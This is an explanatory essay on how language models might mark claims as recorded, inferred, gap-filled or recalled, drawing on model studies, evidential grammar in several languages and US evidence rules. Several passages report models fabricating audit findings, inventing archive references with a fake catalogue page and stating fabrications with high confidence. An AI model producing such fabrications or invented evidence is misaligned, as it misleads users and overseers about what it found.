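# Teaching language models to mark the evidential status of their claims

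## What a mark of evidential status tells the reader

The evidential status of a claim is the kind of support it has: a document that states it, reasoning from such documents, or only its plausibility. A mark of evidential status is any sign that shows a reader which of these it is, such as the word "reportedly", a bracket, a tag, a colour or a link. Some languages have such marks in their grammar. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, can produce claims with very different support in the same tone, and researchers have begun to ask whether the models could mark the differences.

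Take an invented case. A historian gives a model two documents, the 1847 admissions register of a county gaol and the roll of prisoners in the same gaol in January 1848, and asks what became of a man named Thomas Garrick. The model answers:

> Thomas Garrick entered the gaol on 3 March 1847. The gaol released him before the following January. He went home to his family.

The date of entry is a *recorded claim* because it appears in an identifiable source. The release is an *inferred claim*. It appears in no source, but a reader can reason towards it from what the sources contain, since Garrick's name is missing from the January roll. The homecoming is a *gap-filled claim*, a plausible claim that the sources neither contain nor imply, as neither document mentions a family.

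From these labels, the reader can see what checking each claim would involve. For the date, one finds the line in the register and asks how careful the clerk was. For the release, one examines the reasoning, which is shaky. The National Records of Scotland guide *prison registers* lists among the usual entries the date on which a prisoner was "liberated or removed", and a prisoner who was removed had not necessarily been freed. The English registers in Digital Panopticon's *Prison Registers 1770-1951* also have an entry for when a prisoner was removed and where. Garrick may also have been under sentence of transportation. The National Archives' *How to look for records of... Prisoners and convicts* describes such men waiting in prison ships, and some of them never sailed. Or he may have died. The word "inferred" gives the reader a reason to consider these possibilities. For the homecoming,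 the file contains nothing to check, so the historian can only look for new evidence or leave the sentence out.

Language models tend to fill in missing information with lifelike, self-consistent stories. *Critical Confabulation (2025)* treats this tendency as a possible aid in writing about people whom the archives left out. A reader of such a story still needs to know which parts the model filled in.

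### Status, truth and confidence

A claim's evidential status is its relation to the sources at hand, so a mark of status doesn't show whether the claim is true. If the clerk wrote "3 March" for a man who arrived on the 5th, a model that copies the date faithfully makes a recorded claim that is false. An inferred claim can be almost certain. If the register for 1849 shows the gaol admitting Garrick again, he almost certainly left in the meantime, though no line states it. The gap-filled claim that he went home may be true by luck. If a letter from his wife describing his return turned up, a later writer could make the same statement as a recorded claim, although its truth would not have changed.

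Confidence is how strongly a speaker commits to a claim, and it can go wrong independently of the other two. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models (2026)* describes a test in which models from four open families had to state how confident they were in their answers. Their confidence was moderate on correct answers and high on fabrications. The test measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen fabrication. Random guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.28 and 0.36, so the fabrication had the higher confidence in roughly two out of three pairs.

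Other models may well do better, and training can improve calibration, which is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the claims prove right. But even perfect calibration would not reveal a claim's evidential status. A claim marked "ninety per cent sure" could be a date from a slightly careless clerk's register or a good inference, and the reader would check the two in different ways.

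### How a model produces its sentences

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) describe the cycle in *PatchLens*, a tool for teaching non-experts about the process. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, one token is selected, and the software appends it to the text and runs the model again. Each run draws only on the *parameters*, the numbers set in training, and the *context*, the text the model is given, which includes the question, any documents and the part of the answer already written. Once the sentence about Garrick's release is written, it becomes part of the context and makes a sentence about a homecoming likely to come next.

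In retrieval, a search system finds relevant passages and adds them to the model's context. Tools do the same with the result of a calculation or a database query. This matters for marking because a retrieved passage is an identifiable source. But the model still draws on its parameters. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that models often ignore a supplied passage that conflicts with what they learned in training. In one experiment Augenstein reviews, doctored passages swayed models more easily on facts that never change than on facts that change often, which is the reverse of what a user would want.

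Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2025), in *Lost-in-the-Later*, measured how much of a model's answer follows from the text it is given. They gave six models up to 50 sentences about a topic, asked for an account of it, split each answer into minimal statements and tested whether the text entailed each one, meaning that the statement had to be true if the text was. Even with plenty of context, about 30 per cent of a typical answer failed the test, and about 45 per cent for the two reasoning models. The models, which included GPT-4o and o3, are now old, so the percentages may have changed. Whatever the model, the test cannot separate a reasonable inference from an invention, because the text entails neither. Applied to Garrick, it would pass the date of entry but fail both the release and the homecoming.

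A citation does not establish that the source supports the claim, and a source that does support it may have played no part in producing it. Ozturk and Aydiner (2026) draw both distinctions in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*. Retrieval reduces unsupported statements but does not eliminate them, according to *REMORA (2026)*, which describes a voice assistant for personal memories. *Reading Is Not Leaking (2026)* explains that a language model writes the answer and the citation together, and nothing in the mechanism makes the answer follow from the quoted text. In that paper, four models were told to quote their records exactly, but between 1 and 30 per cent of their cited answers, depending on the model, contained a quotation that was not verbatim.

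A language model produces every sentence by the same process, whether or not evidence supports it. The quiz that Lincroft and colleagues wrote for their participants includes a question about a chatbot that cites a nonexistent court case. The correct answer is that the model predicted likely text, just as it does when it produces a true statement. The model produces a phrase like "99% sure" in the same way.

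In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) show that a model's invented findings can look just like its genuine ones. They planted errors in academic papers and asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. Given batches of eight papers, the model found 4 of 144 planted errors and reported others that were in no document, including a "telepathic squirrel". It presented the invented findings in the requested table, with page numbers, supposed original wording and reasons, just as it had presented genuine findings from smaller batches. Parekh and colleagues supplied the papers as links, so the model may have failed to open them, but that makes little difference to someone reading the table.

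An archival case resembles Garrick's. Who Do You Think You Are? Magazine's *My ‘methodology’ was a series of errors* describes how a family historian, Lyn James, asked Gemini for the will of Francis Beaton. Gemini supplied four reference numbers, all of which belonged to other men's wills. When James asked how it had found the record and requested an image of the search result, it produced a fake catalogue page with the word "Archives" misspelt. Later it produced an apology and a step-by-step account of its guesses. Readers can't assume that the apology reveals what happened, because an explanation that a model gives afterwards is, as Lincroft and colleagues stress, more generated text and not a record of what the model did.

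The wording of a question can also invite gap-filling. A historian who asks what Garrick did when he got home, for example, has assumed that he went home. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested six small open models on more than 60,000 made-up terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry". The models treated the invented thing as real 16 per cent of the time when asked whether it existed, and 33 per cent of the time when asked what it meant.

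### Recalled claims

The three statuses so far suit someone working from documents, but much of what a language model produces is written without any document to consult. Asked where Millbank Prison stood, a model without search tools can answer correctly that it stood beside the Thames in London. This is a *recalled claim*, one that a model produces from its training with no source at hand to point to. It is not a recorded claim, because the model can't point to a source, and it is not gap-filled, because many books state the fact. The model also need not have reasoned from anything to produce it. *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (Karakaş and Şimşek, 2026) likewise treats a model's parametric memory as a separate category, alongside direct input, retrieved documents, inference and unsupported generation.

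Human memories tend to carry traces of where they came from. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) summarise the psychological view that memories of things perceived hold more sensory detail, while memories of things imagined hold more traces of mental work. They then tested six open models on word pairs, some given complete and others missing a second word that the model had to supply. When asked about the words' origins only after a whole block of pairs, and without feedback, the models correctly identified 76 per cent of the words they had been given and 38 per cent of the words they had produced. Those words originated within a single conversation, whereas a fact learned in training comes from text that the model cannot reread.

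Readers also cannot easily tell from the wording of a correct, unsourced answer whether the model recalled it, inferred it or filled a gap with a guess. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could reproduce it when given the passage that led up to it, and as known if the model could answer four questions about it, two of them asked in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but the leading models could not recall 25 to 33 per cent without "thinking", meaning producing intermediate text before the answer. Thinking recovered many of these facts. It also produced some correct answers about facts the model had shown no sign of encoding, which Calderon and colleagues suspect were inferred from other facts or were educated guesses.

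### Terms for training and testing

Developers first train a model to predict text in a very large collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. *Supervised fine-tuning* is one of two later methods that matter for marks. Trainers collect prompts together with the responses they want, then adjust the model's parameters to make those responses more probable. For a prompt *x* and a desired response with tokens *y*₁, *y*₂, …, they minimise the sum of −log *p*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁ … *yₜ*₋₁) over the tokens. Each term is large when the model gives the desired next token a low probability. If the desired responses contain marks, the model learns to write marks.

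In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more probable. *Beyond Reasoning (2026)* applies this method to factual recall. Training there reinforced correct answers that the model already produced, though rarely, and made them reliable without adding new facts. This worked only because the model sometimes produced the correct answer, which training could then reward. Likewise, training could not reward a mark that a model never writes.

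Researchers testing these marks need to count both the wrong marks and the claims the model failed to mark. Suppose an answer contains 100 claims, 20 of them gap-filled, and the model marks 10 claims as gap-filled, 8 of them correctly. *Precision* is the share of the marks that are right, 8 out of 10, or 0.8. *Recall* is the share of the gap-filled claims that the model caught, 8 out of 20, or 0.4. (This is unrelated to recalled claims.) Their harmonic mean, *F1*, is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here about 0.53. F1 stays close to the lower of the two, so a model cannot get a good score by marking one safe case or by marking everything. A plain count of correct labels is a weaker test, because a model that labelled all 100 claims as recorded could get as many as 80 right while missing every gap-filled claim. In the audit by Parekh and colleagues, 4 of 144 errors were found,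 a recall of 0.028.

### Why accuracy does not settle the matter

One view is that it will soon stop mattering whether language models should mark the evidential status of their claims, or how they could, because models are becoming accurate enough for readers to accept each sentence as true. This argument has some force for quick questions where little depends on the answer.

It does not help with Garrick. No surviving document bears on his homecoming, so nobody can score that sentence as right or wrong. A model could avoid the risk by stating only what it is sure of, but it would then probably omit the release too, and the historian would lose a useful conclusion. A mark lets the model include the inference without presenting it as something a document records.

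Language models are also prone to error on facts that appear rarely in their training data and follow no pattern, such as birthdays or the admission date of an obscure prisoner. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, we should expect a model fresh from pretraining to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Further training can teach a model to answer "I don't know", but most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or an admission of ignorance, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Developers who optimise for accuracy on such tests therefore encourage guessing, and guesses are the claims that readers most need to see marked.

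Ozturk and Aydiner observe that a factually correct response can still give a reviewer no evidence to inspect, which may limit its use. For example, a biographer who wants to cite Garrick's date of entry needs the page of the register. If the register later proves to be a forgery, the biographer also needs to know which other sentences depended on it.

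## How grammars mark the source of a statement

An English speaker can say "he played soccer" without showing how she knows, but in Tuyuca, a language of Colombia and Brazil, every finite clause needs a verb ending that shows the speaker's source. Such an ending is an *evidential*, a grammatical form that marks how the speaker got the information. Tuyuca has five, which LibreTexts' *Some common types of evidential systems* illustrates with examples that the linguist Barnes published in 1984. Each sentence below means "he played soccer".

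| Tuyuca | Gloss | How the speaker knows |
|---|---|---|
| *díiga apé-wi* | soccer play-VISUAL | She saw him play. |
| *díiga apé-ti* | soccer play-NONVISUAL | She heard the game but did not see it. |
| *díiga apé-yi* | soccer play-INFERENCE | She saw his shoe print on the field. |
| *díiga apé-yigi* | soccer play-HEARSAY | Someone told her. |
| *díiga apé-hĩyi* | soccer play-ASSUMED | It is reasonable to assume that he did. |

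In Tuyuca, the verb endings that mark the source of a statement also mark tense and agree with the subject, so a speaker cannot leave out the source, just as an English speaker cannot leave out the tense. Designers of evidential marks for language models can learn from such grammars which distinctions speakers routinely make and what information listeners lose when one form covers several kinds of source.

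### From two categories to five

In 1988, Willett surveyed 38 languages and arranged the sources of evidence they mark into a tree. *Semantics and Pragmatics of Evidentials in Cuzco Quechua* (Faller, 2002) adapts this tree. The first split is between direct evidence, which comes through the senses, and indirect evidence, which is either a report or an inference. Reports can be secondhand, thirdhand or folklore. A speaker can infer something from results, by perceiving what an event left behind, or from reasoning, by relying on logic, past experience or even a dream.

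Aikhenvald (2004) groups languages by the number of choices their grammar offers, and Aikhenvald (2015), in *Evidentials*, extends the work to about 700 languages. Six meanings recur: sight, the other senses, inference from visible results, assumption from reasoning, report without a named source, and quotation with a named source. Thirteen of the fourteen types in this classification have two, three or four choices, and the other is the Tuyuca type. The fewer forms a language has, the more of the six meanings each form covers. Linguists name the categories inconsistently, which makes languages harder to compare. Keinänen, who studied grammars of 51 languages with at least three evidentials, warns that the varying terms can blur what the categories mean.

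Turkish marks the past tense with two contrasting forms, *-DI*, traditionally called the direct form, and *-mIş*, the indirect form. (The capitals stand for sounds that change with the word.) *Düş-tü* (fall-DI) means "he fell" and suggests that the speaker saw it. *Ahmet gel-miş* (Ahmet come-MIŞ) means "Ahmet has come", but the verb alone does not show whether the speaker inferred this, perhaps from seeing his coat in the hall, or heard it from someone else.

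Speakers of Cuzco Quechua, in Peru, have separate forms for reports and conjectures. Faller illustrates them with *para-sha-n*, "it is raining", glossed "rain-PROGRESSIVE-3RD PERSON":

- *Para-sha-n-mi*: it is raining, and the speaker sees it.
- *Para-sha-n-si*: it is raining, and someone told the speaker so.
- *Para-sha-n-chá*: it may or must be raining, by the speaker's own conjecture.

A speaker can use the conjectural form *-chá* to say that a girl is at school when her bag and uniform are gone and it is the usual hour, but also when merely guessing.

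Even Tuyuca would not separate all the claims about Thomas Garrick, the prisoner in the invented example. His date of entry would take the hearsay ending, since the clerk reports it. The release, inferred from two documents, and the homecoming, an invented family reunion, would probably both take *-hĩyi*. Barnes's examples, as Faller reads them, show speakers using *-yi* only for conclusions from direct evidence. They use *-hĩyi* for a conclusion from a report, as when a speaker states that a woman is in Bogotá because she left last week and said she would be there. None of Aikhenvald's six meanings corresponds to a gap-filled claim, perhaps because people seldom announce in conversation that they have made up a detail to complete a story. Labels for language models still need to distinguish gap-filled claims from inferences.

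Recalled claims have a closer counterpart in how these languages mark common knowledge. Tuyuca speakers use the visual ending for timeless facts that the whole community shares. In Cuzco Quechua, a speaker who has never left Peru can put *-mi* on the statement that Africa has elephants if she learned it from an authority such as a teacher and can say more about the subject, for instance that Africa is a continent. If she merely heard the sentence somewhere, she uses *-si*. Faller concludes that *-mi* marks the best possible grounds for the kind of fact in question, and that these grounds need not be perception. This convention would suit language models badly because it would give a recalled claim the same mark as one the reader can look up in a document.

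Speakers of Cuzco Quechua, unlike speakers of Tuyuca, can omit the evidential. Listeners then normally assume that the speaker has the best possible grounds for the statement, unless the surrounding sentences are all reports. If readers treat a model's unmarked sentences the same way, they will assume that every unmarked gap-filled claim is a recorded one.

The source can also change within a sentence. Aikhenvald gives an example from Jarawara, a language of Brazil, in which a speaker recalls seeing what was reportedly another group's old village. He uses a firsthand form on the verb "see" and a reported form on the noun phrase for the village. A model might likewise write "Garrick, who had gone home to his family, returned to the gaol in 1849", where the main clause is recorded and the relative clause is gap-filled. A single mark for the whole sentence would be wrong for one of the clauses.

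These systems can change as new sources of information appear. According to Aikhenvald, speakers of Tariana, an Amazonian language with five evidentials, have developed new evidential choices over the past thirty years for what they learn from radio and other new media.

### Whether obligatory marking improves memory for sources

Experiments conflict on whether having to choose an evidential with every verb helps people remember where information came from. Tosun, Vaid and Geraci (2013) gave Turkish and English speakers sentences in firsthand or non-firsthand form and later tested their memory for the sentences and their sources. The Turkish speakers remembered the non-firsthand sentences less well than the firsthand ones, while the English speakers remembered both about equally well.

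Two other studies found no difference between speakers of different languages. Papafragou, Li and colleagues (2007) compared three- and four-year-olds learning Korean, which has evidential endings, with English-speaking children of the same ages. The Korean children often produced the endings correctly but had trouble understanding them. On tasks that did not depend on the endings, they reasoned about sources about as well as the English-speaking children. Ünal, Pinto and colleagues (2016) showed Turkish- and English-speaking adults some events directly and only the visible traces of others. Both groups were equally likely to report later that they had seen events they had only inferred. In a 2020 review, Ünal and Papafragou conclude that people share the underlying concepts of knowledge sources whatever language they speak.

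The two adult experiments tested different things, which may explain the conflict. Ünal and colleagues measured memory for events in pictures, which carried no evidentials. Tosun and colleagues measured memory for sentences that did carry them, which is closer to reading a marked answer from a language model. Their result raises the possibility that readers remember a claim less well when it is marked as resting on indirect evidence. It gives no reason to expect that marks improve memory for sources in general.

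### Source and commitment

Linguists disagree about whether evidentials show only the speaker's source or also her commitment, which is how far she vouches for the claim. Some treat evidentiality as a kind of epistemic modality, which covers words such as "may" and "must" that express degrees of certainty. On that view, the Quechua forms would mark certainty, and a source would matter only because it makes the speaker more or less sure.

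Faller's main evidence against this comes from the reportative *-si*. A Quechua speaker can use *-si* to say that some people left her money, then add that they didn't leave her a single sol, and listeners don't hear a contradiction. AnderBois calls this "reportative exceptionality", because speakers normally vouch for what they state. The other two forms don't allow such a denial. For example, a speaker at a magician's show who doubts what she sees avoids *-mi*.

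Faller explains the pattern by stating what must be true for each kind of statement to be sincere. Here *s* is the speaker, *h* the hearer, *p* the claim, and ◇*p* means "possibly *p*".

| Form | Conditions for sincerity | In words |
|---|---|---|
| No evidential | Bel(*s*, *p*) | The speaker believes *p*. |
| *-mi* | Bel(*s*, *p*), Bpg(*s*, *p*) | She believes *p* and has the best possible grounds for it. |
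| *-chá* | Bel(*s*, ◇*p*), Rea(*s*, Bel(*s*, ◇*p*)) | She believes that *p* is possible, and does so by her own reasoning. |
| *-si* | ∃*s*₂ [Assert(*s*₂, *p*) ∧ *s*₂ ∉ {*h*, *s*}] | Someone other than the speaker and the hearer asserted *p*. |

A statement with no evidential already requires the speaker to believe *p*, so *-mi* adds only the grounds. *-si* removes that requirement, and the speaker presents the claim without asserting it. Only *-chá* marks both source and commitment, because inferring something also involves judging how likely it is. Faller's later paper, *A possible worlds semantics for Cuzco Quechua evidentials* (2011), explores an analysis that uses tools developed for words like "must". The account does not extend to every related language. Grzech's *The Non-Evidential Meaning of the Tena Kichwa 'Direct Evidential'* argues that the corresponding *=mi* in a Quechuan variety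 of Ecuador does not mark source at all.

Although *-si* leaves the speaker uncommitted, listeners often accept the claim. *The discourse commitments of illocutionary reportatives* (Faller, 2019) describes a woman who tells her husband, using *-si*, that some traders have brought alcohol, balsam and arnica. She hasn't seen the goods, but she immediately tells him to run and buy them, and he agrees to go. Faller's explanation is that people in conversation are expected to voice disagreement at once, so a speaker who passes on a report without objecting seems to endorse it. Readers may likewise assume that a model endorses a claim when it writes "reportedly" and raises no objection.

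Other linguists treat source and commitment as separate concepts but allow one form to express both. *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models* (Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen, 2025) adopts a scheme from Boye's 2012 book *Epistemic Meaning*, which divides epistemic meaning into evidence and commitment. Evidence is direct or indirect, and commitment ranges from full through partial to neutral support. Giannakidou and Mari define commitment through the set *M* of possible situations that the speaker's information leaves open. Her information state is *veridical* for *p* if *p* is true in every situation in *M*, and *nonveridical* if *p* is true in at least one situation in *M* and false in another. A speaker in a nonveridical state can still lean towards *p* because of her evidence. How far a report commits her can then depend on how much she trusts its source.

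These distinctions matter for any scheme that ranks marks of status from strong to weak. The linguist de Haan proposed such a ranking for evidentials, with sight at the top, then the other senses, then inference, then report. Faller rejects the last step and puts inference and report on separate scales, one for how much reasoning the speaker did and one for how many people the information passed through. Garrick's case supports Faller. The inference that he left before a second admission in 1849 may well be more reliable than a date that a careless clerk recorded, so a single scale that always puts "recorded" above "inferred" would mislead the reader here.

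### Turkish speakers and trust in a source

Karakaş and Şimşek tested whether trust in a source affects the choice between *-DI* and *-mIş* when the kind of source stays the same. They wrote sentences that attribute a claim to a source and stop before the verb, such as "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water ...". The matching sentence replaced the alert with the lady next door. Other trusted sources included the Official Gazette and a hospital notice board, and other distrusted ones included an anonymous Telegram group and a random passerby. A separate group had rated the sources, and the researchers revised or dropped items where the ratings didn't show the intended difference.

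Seventy-five native speakers living in Turkey each completed 20 sentences with a trusted source, 20 with a distrusted one and 20 fillers.

| Source | *-DI* | *-mIş* | Other endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 727 (48.5%) | 347 (23.1%) | 426 (28.4%) |
| Distrusted | 548 (36.5%) | 509 (33.9%) | 443 (29.5%) |

With the other endings excluded, *-DI* made up 67.7 per cent of the choices after trusted sources and 51.8 per cent after distrusted ones. When Karakaş and Şimşek compared only sentences with matching content, the odds of *-DI* were about twice as high after a trusted source (95 per cent confidence interval 1.65 to 2.49). They take this as support for Giannakidou and Mari's approach, but add that it does not settle whether *-DI* is a direct evidential or a plain past tense that only suggests directness.

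The counts also show that a listener learns little from a form that responds to both source and trust. Every claim in the experiment was a report, yet speakers used the supposedly direct *-DI* in 60 per cent of the two-way choices. A listener who took every *-DI* to mean a trusted source and every *-mIş* a distrusted one would have been right only 58 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent by guessing. If a model used one mark for both, its readers might not know whether "apparently" meant that the model had inferred the claim or had found it in a poor source. Separate marks for the kind of support and its reliability would avoid this.

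### Language models on the same task

Karakaş and Şimşek then gave ten language models 200 such sentences, half with trusted and half with distrusted sources. They ran each sentence three times under each of three prompts. The models had to supply a verb under the first prompt, write a completion in the past tense under the second, and choose between a *-DI* form and a *-mIş* form under the third. The table shows the share of *-DI* after trusted and then distrusted sources for four of the models and for humans.

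| | Any verb | Past tense | Choice of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.5 / 88.9 | 97.9 / 84.5 | 78.9 / 66.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, tuned for Turkish | 98.8 / 91.9 | 100 / 97.8 | 60.0 / 44.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.7 / 89.0 | 88.9 / 92.1 | 81.0 / 77.0 |
| Orbita | 67.5 / 81.5 | 76.0 / 57.9 | 91.0 / 84.0 |
| Turkish speakers | 67.7 / 51.8 | | |

Gemma-3 was the most consistent. Its use of *-DI* fell after distrusted sources under every prompt, though the difference under the third was not statistically significant. Orbita showed a significant effect in the wrong direction under the first prompt, but the effect reversed under the other two. Many models also failed to produce a usable verb. Under the first prompt, the share of usable answers ranged from 64.5 per cent for Gemma-3 to zero for a model from the Turkish company Trendyol.

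When the models only had to choose between two forms, most leaned the same way as the Turkish speakers, but no model's effect remained significant after correction for the number of models tested. Karakaş and Şimşek also scored each choice as correct if it paired *-DI* with a trusted source or *-mIş* with a distrusted one. The nine models that answered scored between 50 and 58 per cent, which the researchers describe as near chance. The Turkish speakers' completions, scored the same way, also reach 58 per cent, equal to the best model, Gemma-2. Gemma-2's gap of 16 points between trusted and distrusted sources also matches the human gap. The comparison is rough, since the speakers completed fewer sentences and chose their own verbs, but it suggests that the best models did less badly on the third test than "near chance" implies.

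Another weakness of the third test is that *-DI* was always option A. The Trendyol model chose B for every sentence and another model chose A almost every time, which may reflect a bias toward a letter rather than a verb form.

The choice of models limits the result too. The largest had 32 billion parameters, and half had between 7 and 9 billion. One was a version of GPT-2 with 10 million, and another was tuned for Turkish astrology. The experiment is good evidence that small models handle this contrast unreliably, but weak evidence about the much larger systems most people now use.

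### Models and the English words for inference

English has no obligatory evidentials, so a model writing in English has to rely on words such as "may", "must" and "believe". Li and colleagues tested whether models use these words correctly when the evidence is simple and complete. In one type of story, someone hides a toy in one of three boxes. The toy must be in the third box if the story rules out the other two, but it may be in either remaining box if the story rules out only one. They built 150 stories on this pattern and asked eight open models to choose between "may" or "might" and "must" or "have to".

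The four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters chose correctly 51 to 72 per cent of the time, where guessing would give about 50. The four with 70 or 72 billion scored 80 to 95 per cent. A stricter measure counted a pair of stories as correct only if the model chose "must" in one and "may" in the other. On that measure, Qwen2-7B scored 2.4 per cent and Qwen2.5-72B scored 90.7. Li and colleagues did not test people, but they cite an earlier study of children in which the adult controls scored 97 to 100 per cent on a similar task.

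A second experiment used 30 stories in which one character moves an object without another character noticing. The models had to choose "know", "believe" or "doubt" to complete statements about where the object was and where each character thought it was. The larger models scored between 61 and 73 per cent. They were more accurate on statements of fact than on statements of belief, and none got all eight statements about a story right more than 5.6 per cent of the time.

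These models date from 2024, and newer ones probably do better. Accuracy on the box stories rose from 82 per cent with Qwen2-72B to 95 per cent with its successor, Qwen2.5-72B. All four model families did worse when the right answer was "may", which means they tended to choose the stronger word when the evidence left several possibilities open. This kind of error is still worth testing for in current systems. In Garrick's case, it would turn "the gaol may have released him" into "the gaol must have released him", and the historian would have less reason to look for a transfer or a death.

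## How the law and intelligence analysis sort evidence

A speaker of Cuzco Quechua can use *-si* to pass on a report without vouching for it, but a witness in a US federal court usually cannot pass it on at all. The Federal Rules of Evidence, which govern trials in those courts, sort statements largely by how the speaker learned something, because each way of learning has its own typical errors. The rules also let a judge keep some statements from the jury. Intelligence agencies often have to work with weak evidence, so their rules require analysts to label it.

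Garrick's case illustrates the legal categories. Suppose, contrary to history, that the Federal Rules governed an 1855 lawsuit over his family's farm. The landlord claims the lease ended because Garrick never came back from the gaol. The family says he came home in 1847.

### Witnesses and experts

Rule 602 admits testimony about a fact only if the jury could find that the witness has personal knowledge of it. A turnkey who watched Garrick walk out of the gate can testify that he left, but one who was on leave that week cannot, however sure he is. Neither can a cousin who reasons that a freed man would go home. The rule keeps out guesses that sound like observation. It is easy to meet, since the turnkey's own statement that he stood at the gate can satisfy it, and the jury then decides whether to believe him.

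Ordinary witnesses may also give some opinions. Under Rule 701, the opinion must be based on what the witness perceived, must help the jury and must not depend on specialised knowledge. The turnkey can testify that Garrick looked ill, but not that he had typhus, because diagnosing typhus requires medical training.

Experts may go further, but jurors may defer to reasoning they cannot check. Rule 702 therefore requires the party calling the expert to show the judge that it is more likely than not that the expert's knowledge will help the jury, that the testimony rests on sufficient facts, that the methods are reliable and that the expert applied them reliably. A historian of prisons who passed this test could tell the jury what a name missing from a January roll usually meant, though the jury could still reject that opinion.

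Rule 703 lets the historian rely on material that the jury may not hear, such as another scholar's notes, if experts in the field reasonably rely on such material. The historian generally may not repeat the notes to the jury, because experts could then use their opinions to get around the ban on such material. In criminal cases, even relying on it is now in doubt. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the judges and lawyers who draft changes to the rules, reports that most lower courts read the Supreme Court's decision in *Smith v. Arizona* (2024) as forbidding a prosecution expert to rely on an absent analyst's report made for use as evidence.

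### Reports of what others said

Under Rule 801, hearsay is a statement made outside the current trial that a party offers as evidence that the statement is true. If a neighbour testifies that Garrick's wife told her "Thomas is home", the wife's statement is hearsay if the family offers it to prove that he was home, but not if they offer it only to explain why the neighbour called at the farm.

Roth, in *Machine Testimony* (2017), lists four "hearsay dangers": the original speaker may have been insincere, expressed herself unclearly, misremembered or misperceived. If a neighbour testifies about what a wife told her she had seen, lawyers can question the neighbour about what she heard but cannot question the wife. Rule 802 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence therefore excludes hearsay unless an exception applies.

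A register entry, which a historian would treat as a recorded claim, is hearsay in court because the clerk who wrote it is not there to testify. Rule 803(6) still admits records that an organisation makes as a regular practice, at or near the time of the event, from information given by someone who knew about it, unless the opponent shows a reason to distrust them. The jury would therefore probably see the entry for 3 March 1847. Rule 803(7) also lets the family use Garrick's absence from the January roll to prove that he was no longer in the gaol, if the gaol regularly kept such a roll. The same condition matters when historians argue from silence.

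Other exceptions depend on why the speaker is missing or whether the statement could harm the speaker. If the wife had died, a court might admit under Rule 804 a remark so damaging to her interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if it were true. Rule 807 covers statements that fit no listed exception but have sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness and are more useful than any other evidence the party could reasonably get. A court that admits a statement under any of these exceptions has not found that it is true.

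Rule 805 covers a report inside a report. If the neighbour wrote the wife's words in a letter, the letter and the words each need an exception to the hearsay rule. A single "reportedly" in a model's answer would not show how many people the claim had passed through.

### Facts accepted without proof

Under Rule 201 a judge may accept a fact without evidence if people in the area generally know it, or if anyone can readily check it in a source whose accuracy nobody could reasonably question. For example, a judge could accept that 3 March 1847 was a Wednesday. Judicial notice, as this is called, saves time, but a judge might mistake a contestable belief for a settled fact, so the parties have a right to be heard. The jury must then treat the fact as conclusive in a civil case, but not in a criminal one.

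A model's recalled claim resembles a fact accepted by judicial notice, since neither comes with a supporting document. But a judge may take notice only of what is beyond reasonable dispute, while a model can recall an obscure birthday in the same way it recalls the day of the week.

Presumptions are the law's nearest equivalent to gap-filling. If the people who would normally hear from Garrick have had no word for seven years, courts commonly presume that he is dead, even though nobody saw him die and no document records it. Such rules let a court decide a case when proof is unobtainable or only one side could get it. Under Rule 301, the opponent in a civil case must then produce some evidence against the presumed fact, but the burden of persuading the jury does not shift. Because the rule is known, the opponent can see that the court has filled a gap and can respond, whereas a reader gets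 no notice when a model adds a homecoming because it sounds plausible.

Lawyers also have a mark for claims that they cannot yet support. In a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, they often allege a fact "on information and belief". Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires factual allegations to have evidentiary support or, if the lawyer specifically identifies them, to be likely to have it after further investigation. The family might allege on information and belief that a discharge book held by the county records Garrick's release. The rule discourages invented allegations but still lets people sue when someone else holds their proof. The court may let the case proceed so that the family can demand the book, but the allegation is not evidence, and the court may punish a lawyer who had no basis for it.

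### Circumstantial evidence and chains of inference

The turnkey's account is direct evidence of the release. The missing name on the roll is circumstantial evidence, because the jury has to infer the release from it. The Federal Rules do not rank circumstantial evidence below direct evidence, though many people assume it is weaker. The Supreme Court wrote in *Desert Palace v. Costa* (2003) that circumstantial evidence can be "more certain, satisfying and persuasive than direct evidence".

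Direct evidence, like circumstantial evidence, requires an inference, namely that the witness is right. The strength of either kind depends on how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Multiplying the earlier odds by this number, called the likelihood ratio, gives the new odds. Suppose a neighbour testifies that she saw Garrick from across a field, at the farm one evening. If the chance of such testimony is 0.4 when he was home and 0.1 when he was not, the ratio is 4. Suppose a village shop also has a receipt from June 1847 with what looks like his signature. If the chances are 0.3 and 0.01, the ratio is 30. Starting from even odds, the direct evidence alone raises the probability that he came home to 0.80, and the circumstantial evidence alone raises it to 0.97.

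Inferences do lose strength when each depends on the one before. Someone might argue that Garrick was missing from the roll and so had left the gaol, that he had left and so was free, and that he was free and so went home. If each step has a probability of 0.8 given the earlier ones, the probability that all three hold is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512.

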